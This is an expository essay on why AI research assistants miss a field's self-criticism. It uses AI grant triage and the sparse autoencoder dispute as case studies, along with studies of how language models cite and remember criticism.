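# Training AI research assistants to find a field's internal self-critiques before judging it

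## Why an AI should know a field's self-criticism before judging the field

AI research assistants search a literature, read part of it and write an assessment. People use them to review papers, screen grant proposals and report on whole research fields. A report on a field can be accurate in its details and still treat the field unfairly by raising objections that the field's own researchers have already made, answered or acted on.

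Suppose a foundation asks an assistant whether to fund a small field that builds a tool for reading the internal workings of neural networks. The assistant writes a ten-page report, in which it mainly objects that the papers introducing the tool never compared it with a simpler method that might do as well. It presents this objection as its own finding, but a group inside the field had published that comparison a year earlier. The simpler method won on several tasks, two other groups replied that the tool served a different purpose, and most of the field then narrowed what it promised. The programme officer, whose only source is the report, concludes that nobody in the field had noticed the problem. This case is hypothetical, but researchers who work on sparse autoencoders, a real tool of this kind, have had a broadly similar dispute.

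The group's comparison was a self-critique, meaning criticism of a field's methods, results or aims by people who work in it. Self-critiques appear in limitations sections, conference talks, blog posts and papers that report negative results. They matter especially in AI alignment, where an agenda may have only a few dozen people working on it and may change course within months. An agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems act as intended, with a stated account of how it would help.

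A verdict on a field depends both on whether an objection is sound, which has nothing to do with who raised it first, and on how researchers responded. They may have rebutted the objection, conceded it, changed their methods because of it or left it unanswered. An assistant that has missed the self-critique has missed the response too, which can make its verdict too favourable as well as too harsh. If insiders tested their own tool, found it inadequate and got no answer, the foundation has better grounds for refusing the money than any suspicion the assistant could come up with unaided.

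A more serious worry is that insiders share their field's assumptions and often depend on its funding, so they may criticise only the parts of it they could do without. An assistant that relied on them for its whole list of faults would miss whatever they miss. Outside criticism is therefore also needed, and it will be better if it starts from what insiders have already worked out.

### Strawmen, weak men and steelmen

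A strawman is a distorted version of a position that a critic attacks in place of the real one. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin pointed out that the term covers two different errors. A critic may misrepresent an opponent's view, or may pick a weak opponent, report that opponent's view accurately, and then treat refuting it as refuting the whole side. The target in the second case is called a weak man, a real but poor version of the position. The opposite is a steelman, the strongest version of a position that a critic can construct, which may be stronger than anything its supporters have written. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models can construct steelmen well.

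Someone who checked each sentence of the foundation's ten-page report against its source would find no errors. The founding papers did lack the comparison, and the simpler method might do as well. But the report attacks a weak man, a real but weaker version of the field's position. The assistant judged the field by its founding papers, although the field had since moved to a narrower and better defended position. This misleads readers, who naturally assume that the position under attack is the best one available.

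Human critics often choose a weak opponent because it is easier to beat. An assistant can end up with one unintentionally if its search finds a field's founding papers but misses the later debate about them. It can partly make up for this by giving the dates of the papers it judges and saying that it found no later tests. This narrows the report's claim and lets readers ask about later work.

### How a research assistant works

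The system is built around a language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it, and in doing so learns to answer questions and write reports. Its training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a January cutoff was not trained on a paper from March, and unaided it describes a field as it was in January or earlier.

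A search tool fills part of the gap. The model writes a query, the tool returns a ranked list of pages, and the model opens some of them. In the reading step, some or all of their text is added to the original question in the model's input. In the writing step, the model composes the assessment from this input and what it remembers. A system that plans its own work and runs many searches before it writes is called a deep research agent.

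Two measures of a search are recall, the share of relevant items that the assistant found, and precision, the share of found items that are relevant. Suppose a field has published ten self-critiques, and the assistant returns five of them along with three press articles. Recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and precision is 5 out of 8, or about 63%. An assistant that stopped after finding one self-critique would have 100% precision but only 10% recall, and its reader couldn't tell from the one correct citation that nine others were missing. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because someone must first list everything the assistant should have found.

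### Where AI already judges research

Funders have a strong reason to automate such judgements. The Research on Research Institute found that 12 funders received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022 (Times Higher Education, *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, 2026). At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, competitive applications have nearly doubled since 2017, while the award rate has fallen from 36% to 19% (Thorne, James and colleagues, *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, 2026).

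The "AI triage" dispute of 2026 began with a fairly small call for proposals from CRANE, a network of cyber security researchers funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. On 15 June, CRANE (2026) offered about £580,000 for pilot projects, with at most £50,000 for each. It told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking. Applications closed on 31 July. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person read them, to the dismay of academics. By 5 October, CRANE had promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’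 to be reassessed* (2026).

CRANE had given notice, and what followed was compatible with its promise about the final ranking. But the panel could rank only the proposals that reached it, so for half of the applicants the initial assessment was the decision until the backlash reopened it. CRANE's call also asked for an appropriate method and a contribution beyond existing work. A tool can't assess either from the proposal alone. It also needs information about what the field has tried, what its researchers found wrong with it, and what they do now instead.

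The La Caixa Foundation in Barcelona kept people more involved in the decision. In the foundation's own account, López-Verdeguer and Carbonell Cortés describe an algorithm that detects immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. The foundation says it removes only proposals with no chance of selection, and that reviewers had complained of receiving too many weak ones. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which summarizes a news report, gives figures for one round of the biomedical call. The system flagged 122 of 714 applications, and two human reviewers reinstated 46 of them, leaving 76 excluded. Of the 638 that went on to specialist review, 34 won funding.

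The system's precision, measured against the two reviewers, was 62%, so people overruled more than one in three of its flags. At CRANE, there was no person at that stage to overrule anything. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) describes the saving as a small reduction in the number of reviews.

Science|Business reported scepticism among the foundation's evaluators, along with the objection that the model cannot explain its decisions and works by comparing a proposal's language with earlier material. The system learned from successful past applications, so it favours proposals that resemble the work panels used to fund. If a field has since turned against one of its standard methods, a proposal that uses the old method may resemble those applications more closely than one that avoids it. Newer language models write out reasons for their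 verdicts, which helps applicants contest them, but the reasons may be just as out of date.

Recent evidence on accuracy is not very encouraging. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) score 2,267 British grant applications, and compared the results with the original human scores. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the applications in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Panel members' scores had a correlation of 0.38 with each other but only 0.14 with the model's. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the models' scores are too weak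 to replace the panel but might help to pick out the weakest proposals for early rejection, which is the use that caused the trouble at CRANE.

Sandström and Thelwall found a similar average correlation, 0.22, for 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The highest correlation, 0.33, came when the model was given only the title and summary. A model that does best without the body of the proposal is probably responding to topic and general style. It can hardly be using the argument over a method, let alone a field's later doubts about that method.

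All of these models were small or medium-sized, well below the strongest systems of late 2026, and a better model would presumably score better. But funders may stay with smaller models because proposals are confidential, and Sandström and Thelwall expect that funders will need models they can run on their own machines. The CRANE affair raised the same concern, and the University of Sheffield's project page, *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, lists an article on the funder's defence of its data security. If a funder disconnects its model from the internet to protect applicants, the model can't search the literature unless the funder keeps a copy in-house. Without that copy, the model has to rely on what it learned before its training cutoff.

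Thorne and colleagues worked under this restriction. They planted 42 kinds of flaw, such as inflated budgets and impossible timetables, in copies of six real EPSRC proposals, then counted how often AI reviewers on isolated machines noticed them. Reviewing section by section worked best. A "council" of five simulated personalities used more computation but did no better than a single reading of the whole proposal, and every method missed most of the flaws in clarity. Experienced human reviewers found the AI comments largely valid but too concerned with compliance. The test suits flaws that a careful reader can find in the proposal itself. Recognizing an objection that the field settled last year requires knowledge from outside the proposal, so a system could do very well on this test and still make the mistake in the foundation's report.

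UKRI is moving more cautiously than the network it funds. In September 2026 it announced changes to grant assessment and committed to "maintaining the centrality of human judgement to funding decisions" (quoted in Salmon 2026, *The challenges of grant assessment reform*). UKRI's *Improving the funding service* explains that AI-assisted assessment will start with a retrospective trial, which compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. This is a sensible first step but a limited test, because an AI that repeated a panel's mistake would count as right, and the comparison would not show whether its reasons were current.

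The same questions are coming up beyond grants. The UK Metascience Unit, which studies how science works, wants AI-driven indicators of rigour and impact to add to earlier work on novelty, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports a Research England official's warning that making AI tools acceptable to the public will be a large challenge in the next Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research.

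Sandström and Thelwall write that only a few computer science conferences and one publisher formally support AI in peer review, though reviewers often use it even when told not to. One of those conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations, offered reviewers AI suggestions on reviews they had already written, and 27% of those who accepted the feedback changed their reviews. Those suggestions built on the reviewer's own judgement. A reviewer who instead asks a model to judge the paper relies far more on whatever knowledge the model has.

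### Where self-critiques get lost

A self-critique can be lost or distorted at four points before it reaches the finished assessment. The model may not have learned about it, because it appeared after the training cutoff or because few people discussed it. The search may miss it, since a query for a tool's name tends to return papers that introduce or use the tool, and an assistant that doesn't suspect a dispute has little reason to look for one. The assistant may find the critique but weigh it badly, treating it as conclusive when a good reply exists, or treating a weak reply as a refutation. Or it may understand the exchange but describe it poorly, presenting researchers' qualified concession as an admission of failure, or their objection as its own.

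Modest losses at each step add up. Suppose a field has ten self-critiques and the model remembers two. Searches find half of the other eight, which brings the total to six. The assistant then misjudges the standing of two and garbles another in the writing. Only three of the ten arrive intact, although neither of these later steps lost more than a third of the critiques that reached it. Improving only the search or only the writing would not fix such a report.

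No published system or benchmark appears to require an assistant to find a field's self-critiques and weigh them against the replies before judging the field. Even research on using language models to score single grant proposals is very new. In March 2026, Sandström and Thelwall, and separately Thorne and colleagues, believed they were the first to evaluate the models as reviewers of grant proposals. Six months later, Thelwall and colleagues could still find no published research on how accurately the models score contemporary proposals.

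## An example: how researchers criticised and defended sparse autoencoders

The tool in the foundation's hypothetical case resembles the sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers (people who study how AI models work inside) use to read a language model's internal activity. Between 2024 and 2026, opinion of it shifted from enthusiasm to disappointment, then partly recovered. An assistant's verdict therefore depends heavily on the date of the latest evidence it has.

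As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single position in the list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so the list is hard to interpret directly. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept spread over many neurons and overlapping with others. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network designed to separate these overlapping concepts. It converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and rebuilds the original activations from the few that aren't zero. Researchers can try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. One feature might respond to legal terms and another to DNA sequences.

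The autoencoder approximates the activations x as x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Standard training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Much of the dispute arises because neither term measures whether a feature corresponds to anything the model uses, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check against.

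A linear probe is a simpler classifier. It takes a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether a property such as harmful intent is present, and it learns the weights from labelled examples.

In 2023, two groups used sparse autoencoders to find nameable features in small models. Researchers then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and open models, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, producing a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge. Changing a model's output by altering its internal activity is called steering. This striking demonstration didn't show that steering worked better than asking Claude to talk about the bridge.

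### Three tests in early 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the first large comparison of steering methods. It tested sparse autoencoders against prompting, fine-tuning and several other techniques, using 500 concepts per task. The model receives ordinary instructions while each method pushes it towards a concept. A second language model then rates every response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a response that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero.

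On Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, prompting scored 1.075 at one of the two layers tested. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, scored 0.602, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.191. A very simple method also beat sparse autoencoders, with a score of 0.322. It subtracts the average activations for text without the concept from the average for text with it.

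A month later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on probing rather than steering. They knew of only a few cases in which sparse autoencoders had helped with a practical task, and of only two studies that had found they didn't help. So they collected 113 classification datasets, such as one for predicting whether a headline had made the front page, and trained probes on both autoencoder features and raw activations. They expected the features to help most under difficult conditions, and tried four: very little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training examples.

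Kantamneni and colleagues mainly measured how much a practitioner would gain from adding sparse autoencoder probes to their existing methods. They simulated a practitioner who picks the best of five standard methods on validation data, then repeated the exercise with the probes as an extra option. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose the probes for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall. Adding the probes brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either. Validation data would mislead the practitioner when labels were wrong or test examples were unfamiliar, so for those cases they compared the probes directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. The core results held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. They did not rule out that sparse autoencoders help with other tasks.

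The third result came in March 2025 from researchers who had put a lot of work into the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were on the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, the open collection of sparse autoencoders that several of these studies used. They asked whether a probe could still recognise harmful requests when the wording changed. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, some containing jailbreaks (text written to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They also added decoys, such as a request to put a harmful-looking text into capitals.

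The team had expected sparse autoencoders to do well, because a probe that uses only a few features has less room to learn accidental patterns in its training data. The linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe restricted to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that the task required.

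Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment", and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. The method had still helped them find formatting quirks, such as closing brackets, that revealed which dataset a prompt came from. They pointed out that removing these quirks tilted the comparison slightly against sparse autoencoders, since the linear probes might otherwise have relied on them. They left open the possibility that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder might be working correctly.

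A team this open about its failures can make its field look worse than a more secretive field, but its evidence is also more useful. An assistant should be careful when counting that evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both the February paper and the March post, which makes the two less independent than they appear.

### Comparisons with partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues raised a different kind of criticism in February 2026, when they asked whether the field's standard scores could distinguish a properly trained autoencoder from a partly random one.

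The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so the features each autoencoder found could be checked against the true ones. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and many were rare, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other designs recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, although the TopK result suggests that a better design can sometimes fix the problem.

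They then trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from the small model Gemma 2 2B, and restricted what some of them could learn. In one version, the feature directions stayed at random values. In another, the patterns that switch each feature on stayed random. A third let the directions move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's output.

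This casts doubt on years of reported scores. It doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because the restricted versions were still learning. In the third version, a direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which allows a lot of change in a space with thousands of dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude more narrowly that current metrics can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They recommend their random versions as a minimum check for future work.

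### The replies on steering

Defenders had already answered AxBench in May 2025, two months after DeepMind's post. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that the poor result was partly due to a poor choice of features. Researchers usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that detects a word doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. In their example, amplifying a feature that responds to the word "primary" either had no effect or made the model repeat "school" endlessly. Amplifying a different feature, tied to words for hair, produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

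They gave each feature an output score, based on how likely the feature's associated words become when the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. Features that scored high as detectors of input rarely scored high on output, which would explain why the usual selection method works badly for steering. The table shows the effect of dropping features with low output scores in the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B.

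| Method | Score at layer 20 | Score at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Sparse autoencoder (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, all features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's published scores. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the gain is about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31, so most of the improvement at layer 31 must come from some difference between the two set-ups other than filtering. The filtered scores also cover only the features that passed the filter. Even so, the reply makes it hard to keep treating 0.191 as a fair measure of what sparse autoencoders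 can do, although prompting still scored about twice as high as the best of them.

Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?* on 29 May 2026, calling it a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench. They suspected problems with the choice of features and also with the labels, which AxBench had taken from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. They instead took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball". They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, sparse autoencoders scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Prompting still scored higher, but they suggest that the comparison is unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions.

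Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels, and the results were close to AxBench's. This control suggests that better labels and selection produced most of the gain. But they tested concepts that their own procedure had picked, whereas AxBench fixed its 500 in advance. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler. The procedure also needs labelled data, and one of the original attractions of sparse autoencoders was that they didn't. They don't recommend the method for commercial products, since steering damages the model in a controlled way, but they think it is useful in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

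Later work has treated feature selection as a separate problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the common practice of choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal across several methods and tasks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 included preliminary work that uses features' downstream connections to predict which ones will steer a model.

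All of these replies are about steering, so they don't rebut the probing results of Kantamneni and Smith. Both sides of the steering dispute relied mainly on Gemma 2, a family of small models from 2024, so the scores may not carry over to the far larger systems of late 2026.

### Opinion at the end of 2026

Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, gave his own account in June 2026. He thinks the field rushed into sparse autoencoders without the experimental successes to justify it, and then gave little weight to most negative evaluations. In his view, attitudes changed only when influential insiders began to criticise the method, and researchers then became too negative, treating a tool with limited uses as if it had none.

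Potts is a party to the dispute. He helped write the criticism that he says carried little weight, and he works on rival methods. DeepMind's explanation supports him only in part. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results were not enough to make them change course, and they named AxBench among the outside results that helped persuade them. They also said plainly that sparse autoencoders still had uses, so if opinion did swing too far, their readers went further than they did.

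The large laboratories have since moved away from the ambition behind the method but still use it. In December 2025, Smith and teammates announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on directly useful problems. The Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, now lists that post among the critiques on its *Reverse engineering* page. Anthropic's team was still developing new variants of sparse autoencoders in June 2026, when its monthly update called them "a valuable tool".

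On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are that misbehaviour by real systems increasingly needs investigating and that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons concern urgency, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a concession that sparse autoencoders had failed.

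Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the premise of sparse autoencoders through his work on the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that he and others misread that evidence, and that researchers can study neurons directly. From preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. A companion paper of 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable enough to describe concisely. If the two papers are right, there is much less reason to train a sparse autoencoder.

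It is too early to rely on this. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Goodfire also has money at stake, since OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but noted that nobody knows whether it applies to models whose designs laboratories have not published. Researchers at Anthropic still held the older view in August. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe neurons as contributing to several features at once. They add that even a perfect set of features would leave a model's weights hard to read, because the connections between features would overlap too.

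### The verdict at three dates

Suppose the foundation asks whether to fund research on sparse autoencoders, and the assistant reads everything available and weighs it carefully. With evidence that ends in June 2024, it might write:

> Sparse autoencoders are a promising way to read the concepts inside a language model. Researchers have scaled them from small models to some of the largest, people can name many of the features, and turning up a feature visibly changes what the model writes. Nobody yet knows whether the features match the model's own concepts, and there are few comparisons with simpler tools. We recommend funding only if the applicants make such comparisons.

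The assistant has noticed the right gap. But it misses the critique, because the main comparisons were still months away, and it can't warn the foundation that the simpler tools would win. By April 2025 the advice would be very different:

> Sparse autoencoders have done badly in direct comparisons. They were far worse than prompting and fine-tuning at steering, gave no consistent benefit across 113 probing datasets, and were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Google DeepMind has cut back its research on them. They may still help with exploring a model or debugging a dataset. We recommend against general funding, including for work on steering.

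Each factual statement in this verdict is accurate. It misses the reply, which Arad and colleagues published the following month, and so it treats AxBench's low score as a limit of the method when much of the problem lay in how researchers chose the features. An assistant at work in December 2026 can still produce this verdict if its training data or its search results thin out after the spring of 2025. With the later evidence, it could write:

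> AxBench understated how well sparse autoencoders can steer models. On one small model, they steer almost as well as a standard form of fine-tuning when the features are carefully chosen, though prompting still works better. The replies do not answer the negative results on probing. Tests against partly random autoencoders also show that the usual scores are weak evidence of meaningful features. Leading laboratories still use the method but have turned to more immediate safety problems, and researchers disagree about whether its basic premise is correct. We recommend funding specific projects that compare sparse autoencoders with prompting, linear probes and random baselines.

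The difference would matter to individual applicants. An assistant with the April 2025 evidence would probably reject a proposal on choosing better features for steering, on the grounds that steering had already failed. With the late 2026 evidence, it would recognise that the proposal addressed one of the main open questions. At both dates, it would advise an applicant who wanted to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders to try a linear probe first.

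## What language models remember of scientific disputes, and how old it is

What a model learned in training shapes an assistant's first account of a field and what it searches for, so the assistant can reach an out-of-date verdict. No published study appears to measure directly how much of a field's self-criticism a model remembers. The nearest evidence comes from the references that models suggest when they write about research. Models cite less criticism than researchers do, and the criticism they cite is older.

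### Filling in missing citations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed nearly 64,000 sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers and had language models write replacements. The papers came from the 2025 editions of three leading natural language processing conferences. All of them came out after the models' training cutoffs, so no model could have memorised the missing sentences. For each gap, the model saw the surrounding sentences, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited. It then wrote a new sentence and named the same number of papers.

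Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the purpose of every sentence, both those written by researchers and those written by a model. It could label a citation as supporting, contrasting or only mentioning the cited work. A contrasting citation disputes the cited work or contrasts it with the author's own, for example by saying that the author's new method outperforms it. The judge's input did not include the titles of the cited works or the other version of the sentence.

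One of the papers, about AI agents that work with people in real time, cited Riemer and colleagues (2024) for the claim that language models lack a "functional" theory of mind, meaning that they can't use their reasoning about other people's thoughts to make decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a sentence saying that language models can show abilities like theory of mind. It cited Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) and did not mention the objection from Riemer and colleagues.

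The judge classed 19.3% of the researchers' citations as contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the models' citations. The table also shows how often a contrasting sentence stayed contrasting after a model rewrote it, and how many of the references Liu and colleagues could find in Dimensions, a large bibliographic database.

| Writer | Contrasting citations | Contrasting sentences that stayed contrasting | References found in Dimensions |
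|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 19% | – | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17% | 51% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 45% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% | 47.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% | 39.5% |

Where researchers had written a contrasting sentence, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. They replaced a supporting sentence with a contrasting one in only 3.6% to 7.6%. Relative to their own averages, models contrasted far more than researchers did in Limitations sections and less in Discussion sections. They can evidently write critically when a heading calls for it, so explicitly asking for criticism might recover some of the missing contrast.

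An AI judge may rate other models' prose as more supportive than it is. Liu and colleagues checked this with three human annotators, who labelled 90 of the researchers' sentences and agreed with the judge on 73% of them. For the 77 sentences that GPT-5.1 had replaced, the annotators' majority vote classed 26% of the researchers' citations as contrasting and 37% as supporting, compared with 18% and 55% of GPT-5.1's. The drop in contrasting citations is about six sentences, which is thin evidence by itself. But all three annotators and both of the study's AI judges saw the same change, so its direction is fairly secure, though its exact size is uncertain.

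Many contrasting citations just name a competing method, and a model might have learned of an objection but still write a polite sentence about something else. So we can't conclude that models have learned of only two thirds as many self-critiques as researchers have.

### The age of the criticism

The ages of the cited works are better evidence about memory. The papers that researchers cited for contrast were newer and less cited than those they merely mentioned, averaging 2.25 years old and 322 citations, compared with 3.07 years and 670 citations. The models' contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the researchers', a wider gap than for any other kind of citation. At the upper end, a model's typical contrasting citation was about five and a half years old. By comparison, in the dispute over steering with sparse autoencoders, the criticism and both of the main replies appeared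 within 16 months.

Part of this gap is unavoidable, since researchers writing in 2025 could cite papers published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cited works from before 2024. The gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years wider for contrasting citations than for the other kinds, so the models' training cutoff can't be the whole explanation.

Fame doesn't explain it well either. The bias towards famous papers was strongest for supporting citations, where DeepSeek V3.2 chose works with about 4.5 times as many citations as the ones the researchers chose. It was much smaller for contrasting citations, where Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose works that were cited slightly less than the ones the researchers chose.

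Researchers cited themselves or a direct co-author in almost 10% of their supporting citations, while no model did so in more than 1.6%. An assistant's lack of personal ties should help it judge a small field.

### The same test with web search

Web search did not increase the share of contrasting citations. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 of the sentences, chosen so that each kind of citation made up about a third. Contrasting citations made up 10.9% of the model's citations without search and 10.2% with it, while supporting citations rose from 39.9% to 44.4%. The contrasting share also stayed between 10% and 11% when the prompt included the full paragraph, or the paragraph and the abstract.

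Search access therefore did not make GPT-5.1 more critical. But the model was asked only to reconstruct a sentence, and an assistant told to find a field's critics might do better. The appendix also reports only the tone of the sentences, so search may have brought in newer papers without changing how the model wrote about them.

The study covers one discipline, in English, and citation habits differ between fields. None of its six models is newer than 2025, and several were already old when the study appeared. Stronger models probably invent fewer references, but there is less reason to expect them to cite more critically. GPT-5.1 turned criticism into support in 29% of cases, nearly as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku at 31%.

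### Why memory lags behind a dispute

A language model cannot remember anything published after its training cutoff, and the gap between that cutoff and the present grows as people keep using the model for months after its release.

Models also have weak memory of papers published shortly before their training cutoff. A model learns something better when its training text repeats it often, and other writers need time to discuss, cite and summarise a new paper. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of repetition, using citation counts as a rough measure. He asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were fully correct, 68 contained errors, and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation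 of 0.75). The curve bent at around 90 citations and flattened near 1,200, beyond which the model reproduced references almost word for word.

Suppose the founding paper of the foundation's hypothetical tool has 1,500 citations, the main objection has 60 and the best reply has 10. On Niimi's figures, the model would have nearly memorized the founding paper but would remember the other two only in part. It would remember the claim best, the objection less well and the reply worst, which is roughly the order in which they appeared.

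Niimi also found that the model learned titles and first authors most easily and hardly learned publication years. This is a problem for describing disputes, because a model could recall both an objection and a reply but not which came later. However, the sample was small, and GPT-4.1 chose the papers. Half of them had more than about 800 citations, so the test included little of the obscure work where self-critiques tend to appear. Being able to cite a paper is also different from being able to describe its argument.

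Medicine offers a more direct measure of the lag. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which an official source had replaced one accepted answer with another. In one case, routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks stopped being standard advice. They tested 12 models on the medical reversals without giving them search access. On changes settled years before training, every model scored at or near 100%. On recent changes, accuracy fell to 61% for the small Qwen2.5 7B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5.

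The recent questions may have been harder, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, but a lag would also produce this pattern. Any lag is probably worse for research disputes, because a change in medical guidance comes with an official announcement and wide coverage, while researchers in a small field may record a change of view in a few blog posts.

### Searches that start from memory

A search tool can find material published after the model's training cutoff, but the model still writes the queries. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated how much search agents depend on knowledge already stored in the model. They began with BrowseComp, an established set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Without a search tool, one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

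They then traced where each search query came from. In more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved, and this share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search found a page that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

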